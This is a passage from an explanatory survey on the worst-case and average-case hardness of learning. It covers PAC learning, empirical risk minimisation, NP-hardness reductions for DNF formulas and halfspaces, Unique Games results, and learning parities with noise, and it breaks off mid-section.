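# Worst-case and average-case hardness of learning: when random data make fitting a model easier

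## Fitting a dataset and learning from random examples

Supervised learning uses labelled examples to produce a rule that predicts the labels of new ones. A spam filter, for instance, is learned from mail that people have already sorted. Computational learning theory studies how many examples and how much computing time this requires. For many kinds of rule, the number of examples needed is modest, but no fast algorithm appears able to find the rule that best fits them. The evidence for this difficulty concerns the worst case, the hardest dataset to fit that anyone could construct. Learning theory, however, assumes that data come from a random source, and a typical random dataset may be far easier to fit than the worst one, or just as hard. Since the 1980s, researchers have been trying to work out which is true for which sources.

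### The fitting problem

An example is a pair (x, y). The input x describes an object, usually as a string of n bits or a list of n real numbers, and the label y is the value to predict, which is 0 or 1 in the simplest setting. A hypothesis h is a function from inputs to labels, and a hypothesis class H is the set of hypotheses under consideration. Conjunctions form one small class. For example, over twenty yes-or-no attributes, the conjunction "x₁ and x₄ and not x₉" gives label 1 to the inputs that meet all three conditions and label 0 to the rest. Another class is the halfspaces, which label a point by the side of a hyperplane it lies on. In the plane, the hyperplane is a straight line, with points labeled 1 on one side and 0 on the other.

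A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) puts a price on each prediction. For classification the usual choice is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. The empirical risk of h on a dataset S of m examples is its average loss there:

L_S(h) = (1/m) · Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

With the 0-or-1 loss, the empirical risk is the fraction of examples that h gets wrong. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means finding the hypothesis in H with the lowest empirical risk. If some hypothesis in H fits every example, ERM becomes the consistency problem of finding one that does.

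The consistency problem is easy for conjunctions. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes an algorithm simple enough to run by hand. The algorithm starts with the conjunction of all 2n literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation, and removes every literal that is false on any example with label 1. If some conjunction fits the data, the remaining conjunction fits it too. All the literals of the fitting conjunction remain, because every example with label 1 satisfies them, and each example with label 0 violates at least one of them. Halfspaces require more complex methods, but the consistency problem is still tractable. Each example gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights of the hyperplane, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities whenever such weights exist.

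### Learning from draws

Nothing so far has involved chance. The dataset is a finite list, and its origin plays no part in the problem. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, proposed a definition of learning in which the number of computing steps matters, and the version now in general use runs as follows. There is an unknown distribution D over inputs and an unknown target function c from a known class. Each example is (x, c(x)), with x drawn from D independently of the other draws. The true risk of a hypothesis, also called its error, is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw:

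L_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D

An algorithm PAC-learns the class if, for every target in the class, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It is efficient if the number of examples and the running time grow polynomially in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The definition allows a failure probability of δ because an unlucky draw can produce a very unrepresentative sample, and an error of ε because no sample of reasonable size will reveal how the target labels very rare inputs.

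Learning in this sense is distribution-free, because the learner must succeed for every distribution D. Servedio defends this requirement by arguing that a learner may know little about its environment, so the definition should assume little. Distribution-specific learning is the weaker task of succeeding for one named distribution, such as the uniform distribution on bit strings or the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution on real vectors.

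What connects fitting with learning is a short theorem. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give it in this form: if H is finite and a learner returns any hypothesis in H that is consistent with

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ that hypothesis has error at most ε.

In the proof, a hypothesis is bad if its error exceeds ε. Any given bad hypothesis agrees with a single random example with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are drawn independently, so it agrees with all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so summing their probabilities shows that at least one of them fits the whole sample with probability at most |H|·e^(−εm). When m is as large as the theorem requires, this bound is at most δ. So with probability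 at least 1 − δ, no bad hypothesis fits the data, and the learner cannot return one.

A conjunction over twenty attributes can include each attribute as it is, include its negation, or leave it out, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. Error of at most 5% with 99% confidence means ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Then ln|H| is about 21.97, ln(1/δ) is about 4.61, and 532 examples are enough. With a hundred attributes, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ conjunctions, but the number of examples needed rises only to 2,290.

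The proof works for any D and however the learner finds its hypothesis, even by exhaustive search. But a class that can be learned from few examples may still take very long to search. By the same formula, with the same ε and δ, about 14,000 examples are enough to learn the class of all rules that can be written in 1,000 bits, but exhaustive search would have to go through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Servedio gives the example of a richer class, all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can be learned from a polynomial number of examples given unlimited time.

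### When no hypothesis is perfect

The definition of PAC learning above assumes the realisable case, in which some function in the class labels every example correctly. In practice, labels contain mistakes or depend on information missing from the inputs, so agnostic learning drops this assumption. Examples (x, y) come from an arbitrary joint distribution over inputs and labels, and L_D(h) is the probability that h(x) ≠ y. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a hypothesis whose error is at most ε above the lowest error achieved by any hypothesis in H. If the labels are coin flips, that lowest error is about one half, and a learner that guesses meets the definition.

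When labels are imperfect, there may be no consistent hypothesis, so the earlier argument no longer applies. We can use uniform convergence instead, which means that with enough examples, the empirical risk of every hypothesis in the class is close to its true risk. If the two are within ε/2 for every hypothesis, then the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk has a true risk within ε of the best. For a finite class, 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples are enough. This number is still polynomial, but it is much larger than in the realisable case. The twenty-attribute conjunctions need roughly 21,800 examples by this bound, compared with 532 in the realisable case.

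There are infinitely many halfspaces over the real numbers, so ln|H| is useless for them. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension replaces it, and is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Lines in the plane can split three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but can never split four points in every way, so halfspaces in the plane have VC dimension 3. In n dimensions it is n + 1. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues linked PAC learning to this number. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, state that for a class of VC dimension d, the gap between the error of the ERM hypothesis and the best error in the class shrinks at least as fast as √(d/m), up to a constant factor, for any distribution. If some hypothesis is perfect, the gap shrinks like d/m, up to logarithmic factors.

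As Bartlett and colleagues point out, modern neural networks can match noisy training data almost exactly and still predict well, which uniform convergence over the whole class cannot explain. The classical theory is adequate, though, for the classes in most hardness theorems. For those classes, fitting is sufficient for learning, since a fast ERM algorithm run on enough random examples is a fast agnostic learner.

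### What "hard" means

In complexity theory, an algorithm is fast if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of its input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some fast algorithm solves. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast algorithm can check. A typical NP problem is graph 3-colouring, which is to decide whether each node of a network can be given one of three colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour. Checking a proposed colouring is easy, but finding a valid one may be hard.

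RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve using coin flips, with the following guarantee. If the answer is "no", the algorithm always outputs "no"; if it is "yes", the algorithm outputs "yes" at least half the time. Running it twenty times reduces the chance of missing a "yes" to less than one in a million. RP contains P and is contained in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that some NP problems are outside RP, but nobody has proved it.

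A reduction from problem A to problem B is a procedure that solves A using any algorithm for B. It usually translates an instance of A into an instance of B. For example, it can turn a graph into a dataset that has a consistent hypothesis exactly when the graph has a valid colouring. A fast algorithm for fitting the dataset could then be used to colour the graph. To show that fitting is hard, the reduction must start from the problem already known to be hard, which here is colouring. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would put all of NP into P.

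ERM over halfspaces is NP-hard. Linear programming solves the consistency problem for the same class efficiently, because in that problem some halfspace fits the data perfectly.

Hardness results of this kind have to assume at least that P ≠ NP. If hypotheses are short and quick to evaluate, deciding whether a dataset has a consistent one is a problem in NP, because anyone can check a proposed hypothesis against the examples. Servedio points out that if P equalled NP, consistent hypotheses would be easy to find for every reasonable class, and by the theorem about consistent hypotheses, each such search would give an efficient learner. Theorems about learners tend to make the slightly stronger assumption that NP ≠ RP, because a learner works from random draws and succeeds only with high probability.

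### The form of the answer

A proper learner must output a hypothesis from the class it is learning, while an improper learner may output any predictor that a fast algorithm can evaluate. *Computational Hardness of Learning* (Blum, 2018) uses this distinction to separate hardness results about finding a good hypothesis in a particular class from those about predicting well by any means.

The distinction can decide whether a class is learnable. Take rules of the form "(a and b) or (c and d)", an "or" of two conjunctions, which the literature calls 2-term DNF formulas. Pitt and Valiant, in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), showed that no efficient distribution-free learner can output rules of this same form unless RP = NP. An improper learner gets round the obstacle with school algebra. Multiplying out the rule gives

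(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)

which is a conjunction of short "or" clauses. Treat each possible clause of one or two literals as a new variable, run the striking-out algorithm on these, and a consistent rule appears in polynomial time. It will usually not be an "or" of two conjunctions, and for prediction that does not matter.

Learning with the larger class requires more examples. Over twenty attributes there are at most 3⁴⁰ of the original rules, so about 970 examples would suffice for a learner with unlimited time. The larger class contains the 2⁸²⁰ conjunctions of 820 possible clauses, which raises the bound to about 11,500 examples. This is a modest increase for avoiding an NP-hard problem. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), use the same class to illustrate that even when one kind of hypothesis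 is provably hard to find, another kind may be easy.

### From every dataset to drawn datasets

The theorems above show that an algorithm that fits every dataset yields a learner for every distribution. They do not show the converse, so the NP-hardness of fitting does not by itself rule out a fast learner. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness implies that every fast fitting algorithm fails on some datasets, but it does not establish how common these datasets are or whether a natural source of data would ever produce one. A learner sees only data drawn from D, may mislabel an ε share of inputs, and may fail outright with probability δ.

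A distribution-free learner, however, must work for every distribution D, including one that puts all its weight on the points of a single dataset built to be hard to fit. In that setting, learning from random draws seems much closer to worst-case fitting. The two are further apart when the inputs are Gaussian or when the learner may output any predictor. This raises the question of whether the NP-hardness of fitting every dataset implies anything about learning from random examples, and if so, for which learners and distributions.

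## NP-hardness proofs and the datasets they build

The reduction in an NP-hardness proof for a fitting problem constructs datasets, and what the proof implies about learning from random draws depends on what those datasets look like. The classic example is Pitt and Valiant's reduction for 3-term DNF formulas, each of which is an "or" of three conjunctions, called terms.

### From a graph to a dataset

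The reduction gives every vertex i of the graph a variable xᵢ. Each vertex contributes one example with label 1, in which its own variable is 0 and all the others are 1. Each edge contributes one example with label 0, in which the variables of its two endpoints are 0 and all the others are 1.

Take a graph with four vertices and every possible edge except the one between 1 and 4. It yields nine examples:

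| Part of the graph | x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 1 |
| Vertex 2 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 |
| Vertex 3 | 1 1 0 1 | 1 |
| Vertex 4 | 1 1 1 0 | 1 |
| Edge 1–2 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 |
| Edge 1–3 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 |
| Edge 2–3 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 |
| Edge 2–4 | 1 0 1 0 | 0 |
| Edge 3–4 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 |

Three colours are enough for this graph: red for vertices 1 and 4, blue for 2 and green for 3. To turn the colouring into a formula, write one term per colour, containing the variables of all the vertices that do not have that colour. In the order red, blue, green, this gives

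(x₂ and x₃) or (x₁ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₁ and x₂ and x₄)

The example for vertex 4 satisfies the red term, because that term leaves out x₄ and every other variable is 1. Likewise, every vertex example satisfies the term of its own colour. An edge example has two zeros, at vertices of different colours. Each term leaves out the variables of only one colour, so it includes at least one of the two variables set to 0 and is false. The formula therefore fits all nine examples.

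A formula that fits the data also gives a colouring. Suppose first that the formula has no negated variables. The example for vertex i satisfies some term, and that term cannot contain xᵢ, which is 0 in the example. Give vertex i the colour of the first term that does not contain xᵢ. If an edge joined two vertices of the same colour, the term for that colour would contain neither of their variables. The edge example would then satisfy the term and get label 1, which contradicts the assumption that the formula fits the data.

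Negated variables do not help. A term with two or more of them is false on every vertex example, because each vertex example has only one 0, so we can delete the term. A term whose only negated variable is xⱼ can be true on only one vertex example, the one for vertex j. We can replace it with the conjunction of all the variables except xⱼ, which is true on that example and false on every edge example.

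So a 3-term formula fits the dataset if and only if the graph has a 3-colouring. If we add the missing edge between vertices 1 and 4, the dataset gains the example 0110 with label 0. The graph then needs four colours, so no 3-term formula fits all ten examples.

Since 3-colouring is NP-hard, the consistency problem for 3-term DNF is NP-hard too. Two-colouring a graph is easy, so for 2-term formulas Pitt and Valiant replace the edges with sets of vertices of any size and require that no set be all one colour. This colouring problem is NP-hard even with two colours, and the rest of the reduction stays the same.

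### Drawing from the constructed dataset

A distribution-free learner has to succeed even when the distribution is built from the graph. If D is the uniform distribution on the |S| examples in the dataset S, each example has probability 1/|S|, so a hypothesis that mislabels even one has error at least 1/|S|. When ε is below 1/|S|, the learner therefore has to fit S perfectly. In the nine-example dataset, one mistake adds about 0.111 to the error, so ε = 0.1 rules out any mistakes.

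A proper learner for 3-term DNF would therefore give an algorithm for 3-colouring:

1. Build S from the graph.
2. Run the learner with ε = 1/(|S| + 1) and δ = 1/2. Whenever it asks for an example, pick one from S at random.
3. When the learner stops or runs out of time, check its output against S. Answer "yes" if it is a 3-term formula that fits, and "no" otherwise.

If the graph has a 3-colouring, some 3-term formula fits S, so the learner's guarantee applies and the answer is "yes" at least half the time. If the graph has no 3-colouring, no 3-term formula fits S, and the answer is always "no". These are the error bounds that define RP. The running time is polynomial because 1/ε is one more than the number of vertices and edges. An efficient distribution-free proper learner for 3-term DNF would therefore put all of NP into RP.

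Servedio uses this version, with one distribution over all of S. In Pitt and Valiant's original definition, the learner can ask separately for examples with label 1 and with label 0, so they use two uniform distributions, one for each label, and set ε below the reciprocal of each label's number of examples.

Drawing examples at random changes the problem very little, because the learner almost certainly still ends up with the whole worst-case dataset, in random order and with repeats. After 64 draws from the nine-example dataset, the chance that at least one example is still missing is below 0.5%. For a larger dataset S, somewhat more than |S|·ln|S| draws are enough.

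The reduction does depend on the tiny ε. A graph with 100 vertices and 1,000 edges gives 1,100 examples, of which 1,000 have label 0. A formula that is always false, such as "x₁ and not x₁", mislabels only the other 100, or about 9% of the examples. That is accurate enough when ε = 0.1, so the reduction leaves open whether learning to a rough accuracy is hard. Khot and Saket settled that question in 2008 with a much stronger theorem, which Servedio describes. Unless NP = RP, for any constant k, no polynomial-time learner for 2-term DNF can reach accuracy 1/2 + 1/k if it has to output a k-term DNF formula.

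### The same data in another form

All of this assumes that the learner must output a DNF formula with few terms. The problem becomes easy if the learner may instead output a 3-CNF formula, which is an "and" of clauses, each an "or" of at most three literals. Any 3-term DNF formula multiplies out into a 3-CNF formula, just as in the two-term case, so the striking-out algorithm finds a consistent 3-CNF formula in polynomial time.

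It is instructive to run that algorithm on a dataset made from a graph with at least four vertices. It starts with every clause of up to three literals and removes those that are false on some vertex example. Each vertex example has a single 0, so a clause that contains two different variables without negation always survives. Apart from clauses that are true on every input, like "x₁ or not x₁", nothing else does. What remains is equivalent to

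(xᵢ or xⱼ) for every pair of vertices i and j

which is true exactly when at most one variable is 0. Vertex examples have one 0 and edge examples have two, so the rule fits.

A 3-CNF formula fits the data for every graph, whether or not the graph has a 3-colouring, so a learner allowed to output one can predict perfectly without learning anything about colourings. The halfspace x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ n − 1 gives the same labels. Since the labels are easy to predict, the NP-hardness comes entirely from requiring the learner to output a DNF formula with three terms.

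Similarly, Pitt and Valiant showed that it is NP-hard to properly learn rules such as "at least 5 of these 12 features", which are halfspaces whose weights are all 0 or 1. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* that this hardness depends on the restriction to proper learners, because the class of all halfspaces is efficiently learnable.

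For other classes, nobody knows a way out. Blum gives a similar reduction for the intersection of two halfspaces, a rule that outputs 1 only when two halfspaces both do. The reduction starts from the colouring problem with sets. The all-zeros input gets label 1, each input with a single 1 gets label 0, and each set becomes an input with label 1 that has ones at the set's members. Two halfspaces that fit these labels provide the two colours. Blum notes that no trick like the one for DNF is known here. (An intersection of two halfspaces is also a very small neural network, and reductions of this type show that training networks is NP-hard.)

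Two classes can have nearly identical NP-hardness proofs even though one is easy to predict and the other may not be. Such a proof is useful to someone who needs the answer in a particular form, such as a short rule that a person can read. It establishes very little about how hard prediction alone is, and proving NP-hardness for learners that may output a hypothesis in any form is difficult for separate reasons.

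### Halfspaces with imperfect labels

Blum has a short proof that ERM over halfspaces is NP-hard when no halfspace fits the data perfectly. It reduces from maximum independent set, the problem of finding the largest group of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The dataset it builds has one variable per vertex. The all-zeros input has label 0. Each vertex gives an example with label 1 in which only its variable is 1, and each edge gives an example with label 0 in which only the variables of its two endpoints are 1.

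Consider a halfspace w·x ≥ w₀ that is right on every example with label 0. The all-zeros input forces w₀ to be positive. If the halfspace is also right on two vertices, both of their weights are at least w₀. An edge between them would give a sum of at least 2w₀ and get the wrong label, so there is no such edge. The vertices that the halfspace gets right therefore form an independent set. Conversely, given an independent set, weight 1 for its members, −1 for the rest and a threshold of 1/2 get all of its members right. In the four-vertex graph above, the largest independent set is {1, 4}, and the halfspace

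x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1/2

is wrong only on vertices 2 and 3. One detail remains, which is that ERM might sacrifice an edge example to gain several vertex examples. Repeating each example with label 0 more times than there are vertices makes that a bad trade.

This shows only that the exact optimum is hard to find. Out of thousands of examples, the best halfspace may classify just one more correctly than the second best, and an agnostic learner with a typical ε would not need to distinguish them.

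Two papers from 2006 removed this limitation, one by Feldman and colleagues for real-valued inputs and one by Guruswami and Raghavendra for bit strings. For any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish datasets on which some halfspace correctly classifies a 1 − ε share of the examples from datasets on which no halfspace correctly classifies more than a 1/2 + ε share. Here ε describes the data, not the learner's accuracy. As Servedio puts it, properly learning halfspaces is hard "even to 51% accuracy". If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can always find a halfspace that is right on 51% of the examples, even if one exists that is right on 99%. Predicting the more common label for every input gets at least 50%.

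The gap is wide enough to rule out even learners with loose accuracy requirements when examples are drawn uniformly from the dataset. If the best halfspace has error 0.01, an agnostic proper learner with accuracy parameter 0.4 must return a halfspace with error at most 0.41, which is well within the range the theorem shows is hard to achieve. Servedio also reports a 2009 extension showing that the problem remains hard when a single conjunction is right on 1 − ε of the examples and the learner may return any halfspace. Allowing a somewhat richer class of hypotheses therefore does not help here as it did for DNF.

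Going from no wrong labels to 1% wrong labels makes the problem hard in this proof because the dataset is built with the examples that contradict the halfspace placed where they cause the most difficulty. If each label instead flips independently with a fixed probability below one half, polynomial-time algorithms can learn halfspaces under any distribution of the inputs.

### Polynomial thresholds and the Unique Games theorem

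Polynomial threshold functions are a natural next step up from halfspaces. A degree-d polynomial threshold function labels an input by whether a polynomial of degree at most d is positive there. Degree 1 gives the halfspaces, and degree 2 allows boundaries such as circles. Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues (2010), in *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions*, proved two theorems about these hypotheses:

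- If some halfspace is right on 1 − ε of the examples, finding a degree-2 threshold function that is right on 1/2 + ε is NP-hard.
- If some degree-d threshold function is right on 1 − ε of the examples, no polynomial-time algorithm can find one that is right on 1/2 + ε, for any constant d above 1. This theorem assumed the Unique Games Conjecture.

Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes one of r values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of either one determines the value of the other, as in x − y = 3 modulo 7. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, we can find it easily by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. But Khot conjectured that, for any small ε and δ and a large enough r, it is NP-hard to tell games in which some assignment satisfies a 1 − ε share of the constraints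 from games in which none satisfies more than a δ share.

OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, and *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists it among the results formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. According to the summary in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the theorem gives a deterministic polynomial-time reduction to unique games from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about satisfying logical formulas. Any theorem that assumed the conjecture can now use this reduction instead. The second theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore becomes an NP-hardness result, and its consequence for learners now depends only on the assumption that NP ≠ RP.

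The practical effect on learning theory is smaller than this suggests. Servedio also lists a 2018 paper on learning halfspaces with low-degree polynomial thresholds. It extended the first theorem from degree 2 to every constant degree without using the conjecture. A halfspace is a degree-d threshold function, so the 2018 result already implied the conclusion that had depended on Unique Games. The theorems above on DNF formulas and agnostic halfspaces do not depend on the conjecture either.

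Unique games are also of little use in the realisable case, because a perfectly satisfiable game is easy to solve. Hardness there has to come from problems that stay hard when a perfect solution exists. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026), in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, proved hardness for one such problem, in which up to four values of one variable may go with a single value of the other. It follows that colouring a 3-colourable graph with k colours is NP-hard for any constant k; the previous record was k = 5. A k-term formula that fits Pitt and Valiant's dataset gives a k-colouring, so 3-term DNF is hard to learn even if the learner's formula may have any constant number of terms. Khot and Saket had already proved this for learning, so here too the 2026 result gives a second proof.

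Another 2026 result contradicts an assumption behind some learning theorems. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October, also with a Lean formalisation. Servedio's survey, written a year earlier, includes a lower bound on the time needed to learn DNF formulas and decision trees with DNF hypotheses, which assumes the randomised form of the conjecture. A fast deterministic algorithm for 3SAT refutes that form too, so the lower bound is no longer supported. Results that assume only P ≠ NP or NP ≠ RP are unaffected.

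### Distributions built from the instance

Pitt and Valiant wrote that their proofs "indicate infeasibility for particular distributions only" and that natural families of distributions might still allow learning. Blanc and colleagues make the same point about hardness reductions in general. These reductions often put all the probability on a few carefully chosen inputs, which is impossible if the inputs must be uniform.

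For a graph with 100 vertices, the colouring reduction uses at most 5,050 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. A uniformly random input is one of them with probability at most about 4 × 10⁻²⁷, so a learner with uniform data would almost certainly never see the hard examples. If the three colours are about equally common, each term in a formula that fits those examples contains at least 66 variables. A uniform input then satisfies the whole formula with probability below 10⁻¹⁹, so a learner that always answers 0 is almost perfectly accurate. The colouring reduction therefore gives no evidence that 3-term formulas are hard to learn from uniform data, though this does not show that all of them are easy.

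The hard distribution also changes with the graph. If NP ≠ RP, the theorem implies that every fast proper learner for 3-term DNF fails on some of these distributions, but it does not show that all such learners fail on the same one.

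## Ways to state hardness for drawn data

We can conclude that learning is hard for data from one particular source, such as uniformly random bit strings, only if a theorem shows that every fast learner fails on that single distribution. Several kinds of statement fall between worst-case hardness of fitting and such a theorem. They differ in how much of the problem an adversary chooses rather than being drawn at random.

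### From every dataset to a random target

The table runs from the strongest demand on an algorithm to the weakest. The algorithm's output is h, and c is the target function.

| The algorithm must succeed for | What success means |
|---|---|
| Every dataset | For every S, h has the lowest empirical risk in H |
| Every distribution | For every D and every c, L_D(h) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the examples |
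| Every samplable distribution | The same, but only for those D from which an efficient program can draw |
| One named distribution, any target | D is known in advance; for every c, L_D(h) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the examples |
| One named distribution, random target | D and a distribution P over targets are known in advance; L_D(h) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ over both c and the examples |

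Every row except the top one describes the realisable case and has an agnostic version. Each demand on a learner also has a proper and an improper form.

An algorithm that meets one of these demands also meets the ones below it, with two provisos. An algorithm that fits every dataset is a learner only if the class is small enough for a good fit to carry over to new examples, and the named distribution must be samplable, as the uniform distribution is. So if no fast learner can handle random targets on uniform inputs, no fast algorithm can meet any of the stronger demands for the same class. The reductions from NP-hard problems build a new distribution for each instance, so they do not show hardness for the last two rows, where D is fixed in advance.

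Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, defend the restriction to samplable distributions. They argue that if a distribution is intractable to sample from, collecting the data is already infeasible, however fast the learner is.

In their survey, Goldberg and colleagues call learning with a random target "heuristic learning". Their definition uses a single probability over the target, the examples, the learner's coin flips and a fresh input whose label the learner must predict. If the overall chance of a wrong prediction is 1%, the learner's error exceeds 10% in at most a tenth of all runs, but those runs may include every run on some targets. Many problems in cryptography have this form. In an attack on public-key encryption, key generation draws the target function and encryption draws the examples, so an attacker who predicts well for most keys has broken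 the system even if the attack fails on a few.

A definition can also combine a random target with an unknown input distribution, in which case the order of the quantifiers matters. *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (Karchmer, 2023) requires that most targets be learnable under every distribution. A weaker definition requires only that each distribution have most targets learnable under it, and these targets can differ between distributions. A learner could meet the weaker requirement while failing on a different 1% of targets for each distribution, so there might be no target that it learns under every distribution. This matters for boosting, the standard method for turning a learner that barely beats guessing into an accurate one. Boosting reruns the learner on reweighted versions of the data, so the same target has to stay learnable as the distribution changes.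 Karchmer's definition guarantees this for most targets, but the weaker one may not.

A claim that learning is hard on average needs to specify how the targets are drawn, because that choice can determine whether they are efficiently learnable. Karchmer considers majority votes of halfspaces. If any efficient program chooses the voters from a fixed list of polynomially many halfspaces, the resulting targets are efficiently learnable in the sense just described. But an earlier hardness proof by Klivans and Sherstov gives another efficient way to draw such majority votes, and no efficient learner can handle the targets it produces if certain lattice problems are hard.

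### Fitting a drawn dataset

All the rows below the first concern prediction on fresh examples. We can also keep the original fitting problem and simply draw the dataset. Let D be a joint distribution over labelled examples and let S consist of m independent draws from it. Average-case ERM under D is the task of finding, with probability at least 1 − δ over S, a hypothesis h in H such that

L_S(h) ≤ min L_S(h′) + ε, with the minimum over all h′ in H

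For large enough samples, this is the same problem as proper agnostic learning under D. The proof uses uniform convergence. If the sample size m is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H has empirical risk within ε of its true risk. For a finite class, ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²) examples are enough.

Suppose first that h solves average-case ERM, and let h* be the hypothesis in H with the lowest true risk. Then

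L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + ε ≤ L_S(h*) + 2ε ≤ L_D(h*) + 3ε

so h is within 3ε of the best in the class on fresh data. In the other direction, suppose we have a proper agnostic learner for D. Give it examples from S, which must contain as many as it needs, and it returns some h with L_D(h) ≤ L_D(h*) + ε. Let g be the hypothesis that fits S best. Then

L_S(h) ≤ L_D(h) + ε ≤ L_D(h*) + 2ε ≤ L_D(g) + 2ε ≤ L_S(g) + 3ε

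The bound holds for all hypotheses at once, so it applies to h even though the learner chose h by looking at S. In either case, the tolerance grows from ε to 3ε and the failure probability from δ to at most 2δ. Up to these constants, random data therefore make approximate fitting easy exactly when the class has a fast proper agnostic learner for that distribution.

The sample must be large. For almost any n + 1 points in n-dimensional space, and any labels on them, some halfspace fits perfectly. A perfect fit to so few examples is therefore easy to find and is no evidence that the halfspace will predict fresh data well.

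The equivalence does not cover exact minimisation. For conjunctions over twenty attributes, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a sample size of 5,454, and the tolerance of 3ε amounts to 818 examples. A learner can meet its guarantee and still get 818 more examples wrong than the best conjunction does. More data do not close this gap. With a million examples the tolerance falls to about 1.1%, but that is about 11,000 examples, because the tolerance shrinks like 1/√m while each misclassified example adds 1/m to the error rate. So the exact optimum may be hard to find on typical drawn datasets even when the class is easy to learn.

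A distribution-free learner gets round this in the realisable case if its examples are drawn repeatedly from S itself and ε is set below 1/|S|, as in the 3-colouring reduction. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) uses a looser version of this method. To distinguish datasets that some hypothesis fits from datasets with a different random origin, it runs a learner on random draws from S and checks whether the learner's error on S is below a fixed threshold. In both cases the learner's examples come from the uniform distribution on S, so a learner guaranteed to work only under D has no guarantee there, even if S was drawn from D.

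### Three-term formulas on uniform inputs

Specifying the distribution can make proper learning of 3-term DNF much easier. Under the uniform distribution, a term with k literals is true with probability 2^(−k), so a term with more than log₂(3/ε) literals is true on less than a fraction ε/3 of inputs. The target has at most three terms, so deleting all terms above this length changes the label on less than a fraction ε of inputs. For ε = 0.1 the cut-off is about 4.9, so we can delete every term with five or more literals.

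What is left is small enough to search:

1. List every term with at most k literals, where k is log₂(3/ε) rounded down. There are at most (2n + 1)^k of them.
2. Form every "or" of up to three listed terms, which gives at most (2n + 1)^(3k) formulas.
3. Output the formula with the lowest empirical risk.

Some formula on the list has error below ε. If the sample is large enough that empirical and true risks differ by at most ε/2, the output has error below 2ε. For any constant ε, the number of formulas is polynomial in n. The learner is proper because its output is a 3-term DNF formula.

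This differs from the worst case, where Khot and Saket's theorem rules out fast distribution-free proper learners even at rough, constant accuracy, unless NP = RP.

This algorithm can be impractical even when it runs in polynomial time. With 100 variables and ε = 0.1, there are about 64 million short terms and 4 × 10²² formulas to try, although about 11,500 examples are enough to choose among them. The exponent also grows with log(1/ε). If ε shrinks like 1/n, the search takes n^(O(log n)) time, which is more than polynomial, so the algorithm does not meet the strict definition of an efficient learner. Servedio traces the idea of dropping long terms to a 1990 paper by Verbeurgt, who used it to learn DNF formulas with any polynomial number of terms in time n^(O(log(n/ε))).

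The argument works only if long terms are rarely true, and random inputs alone don't guarantee this. Suppose the 100 variables are still independent but each is 1 with probability 0.99, as might happen if each recorded that some rare word was absent from an email. A conjunction of 66 of them is then true about 52% of the time, so deleting it could change the formula's output on up to about half of the examples.

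### Parities and noise

A parity function adds up some of the input bits modulo 2. A hidden string a of n bits says which ones, and the label of x is

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ modulo 2

Each correctly labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknown bits of a. Suppose n = 3 and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1 and 111 with label 0. The equations are a₁ + a₂ = 1, a₂ + a₃ = 1 and a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0. Subtracting the first from the last gives a₃ = 1, and then a₂ = 0 and a₁ = 1. Gaussian elimination solves such systems for any n in polynomial time. Since it solves the consistency problem, it learns parities under every distribution. With uniform inputs, it usually finds a itself. For n = 100, 110 examples leave more than one solution with probability below 0.1%.

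Now change the label of 111 from 0 to 1. The solution becomes a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1, a₃ = 0, and every bit of the answer is wrong. Elimination works by adding equations together, so it also adds up their errors. If each label is wrong independently with probability η, the sum of k equations is wrong with probability

(1 − (1 − 2η)^k)/2

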